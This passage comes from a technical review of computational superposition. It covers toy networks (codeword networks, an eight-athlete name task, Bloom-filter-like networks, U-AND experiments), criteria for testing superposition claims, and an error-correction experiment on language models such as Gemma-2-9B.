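The remaining 12% or so is only partly explained. Weights within the codewords vary, and neurons that serve more features tend to have smaller weights. The number of features a neuron serves accounts for about 67% of the variance in the weights, but the best weights still vary almost as much when every neuron serves the same number of features. The trained read-off also differs slightly from the pseudoinverse, and no hand-designed network matched the trained one.

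This is the best evidence so far that training can produce computational superposition in the function-counting sense. It is weaker evidence under definitions that require packed inputs, because the main network receives its 100 features separately. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also trained a larger network with 1,000 features packed into 500 dimensions and 500 neurons. The error was again spread fairly evenly, with a standard deviation of 6% of the mean, but they did not check whether this network uses codewords.

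### Eight names with six neurons or two

The name-recognition task from 2026 has two fully understood solutions, only one of which uses the same neurons for several features. The input is a first name and a last name, each with its own coordinate. The network has to output whether they form the name of one of eight famous athletes, as "Babe Ruth" does and "Peyton Ruth" does not.

The first solution uses six neurons and identifies a correct pair by how many of them fire. Each athlete has a different code of three binary digits. Neurons 1, 2 and 3 each add up the names of the athletes whose first, second or third digit is 1, and neurons 4, 5 and 6 do the same for the digit 0. All six have a bias of −1, so a neuron fires only if it receives both names. A correct pair always fires three neurons. A mismatched pair fires one neuron for each digit on which the two athletes agree, which is at most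 two.

| Input | Neurons that fire | Votes | Output with threshold 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babe Ruth | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | famous |
| Peyton Manning | 1, 3, 5 | 3 | famous |
| Peyton Ruth | 1, 3 | 2 | not famous |
| Babe Jordan | none | 0 | not famous |

Doubling the number of athletes adds one digit and therefore two neurons, so 64 athletes need only 12 neurons instead of 64.

The second solution needs two neurons for any number of athletes, as long as no name appears in more than one pair. Each first name gets a different positive number, and the matching last name gets the negative of that number. One neuron computes the ReLU of the sum and the other computes the ReLU of minus the sum. The output of each neuron lowers the score for "famous". In the table, Babe has the number 5 and Peyton has 8.

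| Input | Sum | Neuron that fires | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babe Ruth | 5 − 5 = 0 | none | famous |
| Peyton Manning | 8 − 8 = 0 | none | famous |
| Peyton Ruth | 8 − 5 = 3 | the first | not famous |
| Babe Manning | 5 − 8 = −3 | the second | not famous |

The two neurons compute a single function, whether the sum is zero, for the task's single output. Every correct pair leaves both neurons at zero, so no readout of the layer, however powerful, can distinguish Babe Ruth from Peyton Manning. Under any definition that counts new features against neurons, the layer has one new feature and two neurons. Counting each athlete as a separate function would instead give a million ANDs for two neurons, the most impressive example in the section.

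The trick also works only for some lists of pairs. Suppose the names A and B are a correct pair, and so are A and C, and D and B. Then B and C must have the same number, so D and C also cancel, even if they are not a correct pair. The method therefore doesn't work for an arbitrary list of ANDs.

The voting network keeps the athletes distinct. A later neuron can detect Babe Ruth by adding neurons 1, 2 and 3 and applying a threshold of 2.5. Whether this counts as computational superposition depends on the read-off. Without a threshold, the best linear reading for Babe Ruth is a third of that sum minus 1/3, which gives 2/3 for Babe Ruth and up to 1/3 for other inputs. This error of 1/3 is worse than the error of 1/4 from a weighted sum of the two names before the layer. By the ε-linear standard, the six neurons therefore make individual athletes harder to read. They do add the combined answer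 "famous", which no weighted sum of the names can give with an error below 1/2. With 64 athletes and 12 neurons, the error for a single athlete rises to 5/12, so the saving in neurons reduces accuracy.

The researchers who devised the task also trained a network with six neurons. It mixed the two methods, with a couple of neurons voting for correct pairs and the others working in pairs that cancel. Perfect accuracy therefore does not show which method a network uses. They suspect that voting is more useful in larger networks, where later layers may need the athlete's identity, but they have no evidence yet.

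### Other trained networks

Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, trained a network to detect which few words from a large vocabulary are active in a weighted sum of word vectors. The network has to give each active word the same probability, regardless of its weight. Both the input and the hidden layer's output pass through a space with far fewer dimensions than there are words, so this network comes closer to Adler and Shavit's definition than any other trained network discussed here.

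The network learned to give each word a random-looking set of positions. The hidden layer marks every position that an active word uses, at roughly the same level however strongly the word was present. A word then gets a high score if all its positions are marked. This closely resembles a Bloom filter, a data structure for testing whether an item belongs to a set. A Bloom filter never misses an item in the set, but it sometimes accepts one that isn't, because other items have together marked all its positions. For example, with 100 positions and ten different ones per word, five active words mark about 41 positions, and the chance that all of a sixth word's positions are among them is about 1 in 13,000. With 200 positions and 20 per word, the chance is about 1 in 190 million.

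Gibson's network made this kind of mistake. On a small share of inputs, one extra word received about the same probability as the correct ones, and all its positions were marked. The explanation doesn't account for how evenly the network divides the probability. The count of nonlinearities is also debatable, because the last step (the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities) applies an exponential to every word's score. Like the output ReLUs of 2022, the softmax can suppress small false signals without using any hidden neurons.

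Newgas trained networks on U-AND with 100 separate inputs, three of them on, and typically 1,000 neurons for the 4,950 ANDs. Every neuron has a weight of roughly 0.1 from about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 from the rest. With a bias of 0.05 and no other inputs on, the neurons fall into four groups for any pair of inputs:

| Inputs on | Both weights 0.1 | 0.1 and −0.25 | −0.25 and 0.1 | Both weights −0.25 |
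|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| first only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the outer two columns, subtracting the middle two and multiplying the result by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND. The networks still used this dense pattern when they had 4,950 neurons, enough for each AND to have its own. Shared neurons therefore don't imply that a layer had too few.

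The pattern breaks down when about ten or more inputs are on, especially if the network has no more neurons than inputs. Some networks then output about 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs, which is not an AND. In others, training barely changes the hidden weights from their random starting values, and the output depends on the trained read-off.

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) looked for codes like those in Adler and Shavit's construction. They trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 neurons and one output to compute the OR of eight ANDs. After training, the two inputs of each AND had positive weights on a common set of neurons. These sets overlapped, so that one neuron responded to four of the ANDs. The first-layer weights were enough to reconstruct the formula.

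In larger experiments with 32 inputs and ANDs of four inputs each, errors began to build up when the number of ANDs reached the number of neurons. Adler and colleagues conclude that they did not really achieve superposition, but their explanation of the limit suggests that the experiment's design is partly responsible. About half of the n neurons push the output toward "true", and about half of each such neuron's input weights are positive. With ℓ inputs, this leaves roughly nℓ/4 positive weights. An AND of four inputs uses four of them per neuron, so there are about nℓ/(16k) neurons for each of k ANDs. Errors appear when this number drops below about 2. With 32 inputs that happens at k = n, as observed. With 64 inputs, the formula predicts a limit of k = 2n, but they did not vary the number of inputs to test this. They report that networks trained on smaller ANDs can handle many more of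 them.

### Evidence that would settle a case

A claim of computational superposition needs a baseline scored with the same error measure, and whether the network beats that baseline can depend on the measure. In the network trained on fourth-power error, an active feature's output has a slope of 0.81. The rank limit then implies that when one feature has the value 1, the other 99 outputs have a root-mean-square error of at least 0.08. The total squared error is at least 38% higher than the naive solution's, but the fourth-power error on the training distribution is 28 times lower. The right measure depends on what the next layer needs.

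The baseline should also be the best network that doesn't share neurons. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried one that computes half the features exactly and adds a constant to the other outputs, which reduced the factor of 28 only to 26. Where possible, there should be a random control too. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* shows why by measuring how close networks come to the smallest average interference that any linear read-off allows for a given number of features and dimensions. Random directions come within 0.05% of this minimum, and networks trained on fourth-power error come equally close, so we can't use closeness to the minimum to judge what training achieved. Comparing how many features can be on before detection fails is more informative. By that measure, the trained networks beat random directions by a factor of 1.42 at the smallest width and 1.18 at the largest.

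The target must contain only the functions being tested. The target for Braun's network didn't meet this condition. Newgas's sums of two inputs suggest a related problem, which is that a network can reduce its loss on a nonlinear target with a linear function. Training a version without ReLUs on the same task shows how much of the loss a linear network can remove. Training only the read-off is the equivalent check for random hidden weights.

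Errors need to be measured separately for each feature, both when it is on and when it is off. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report similar errors across 100 features, averaging each feature's error over inputs where that feature is positive. These averages show that the network ignores no feature, which the total loss alone can't show, but they leave out most of the false readings, which the total loss includes. Measuring only false readings would be just as misleading, since a network that always outputs zero has none.

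Interventions test whether a network uses a proposed mechanism, but a successful intervention may fit more than one definition. The naive solution would pass the codeword swap for the 50 features it computes, because moving a value from one neuron to another changes the output to the second neuron's feature. The swap shows what identifies a feature inside the network, but showing that there are more features than neurons requires the comparison with the baseline. These two tests are enough for a network with one hidden layer and a fixed read-off, but a deeper network also requires changing the proposed feature and checking that later layers respond as they should.

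### Large language models

Most of these tests can't be run on a language model, because nobody has a list of its true features. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tests an indirect prediction instead. A network that computes on features in superposition over many layers has to remove interference without removing the features, so it should be more sensitive to a change along one feature's direction than to a change of the same size along a mixture of two feature directions.

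One experiment turned the activation vector at an early layer towards a chosen direction, keeping its length the same, and measured how far it had to turn before a late layer changed substantially. This was repeated for mixtures of two directions, and the results were summarised with an exponent p. If p = 2, a mixture has the same effect as a pure direction of the same size. If p is above 2, the mixture has to be larger to have the same effect. For two directions of equal sensitivity, an even mixture must be √2 · 2^(−1/p) times as large, which is about 5% larger for p = 2.3 and 41% larger in the limit of very large p.

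For directions that separate concepts such as gender, sentiment or languages, the median exponent was 2.30 in Google's Gemma-2-9B and also above 2 in five other open models. Directions from a sparse autoencoder, tested only in Gemma, had a median of 2.19. Random directions and other controls had exponents of about 2.0, and gradually rotating the concept directions towards random ones lowered the exponent to 2. In a toy network with known features, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions and between 2.3 and 2.6 for moderately wrong ones. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore think that the exponent for a language model's true features could be well above 2.3.

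The effect is small but consistent, and has other possible explanations. The models may have learned to be robust to small changes, or they may push unusual activations back towards typical ones without treating individual features specially. In preliminary experiments, directions chosen to have a high exponent often did not behave like features. As of late 2026, there is evidence that several language models treat some candidate feature directions differently from mixtures of them, as computing in superposition would require. The experiments don't compare the number of functions a layer computes with its number of neurons, so they don't show computational superposition as this section's toy networks can. The models are also fairly small, with at most 9 billion parameters.
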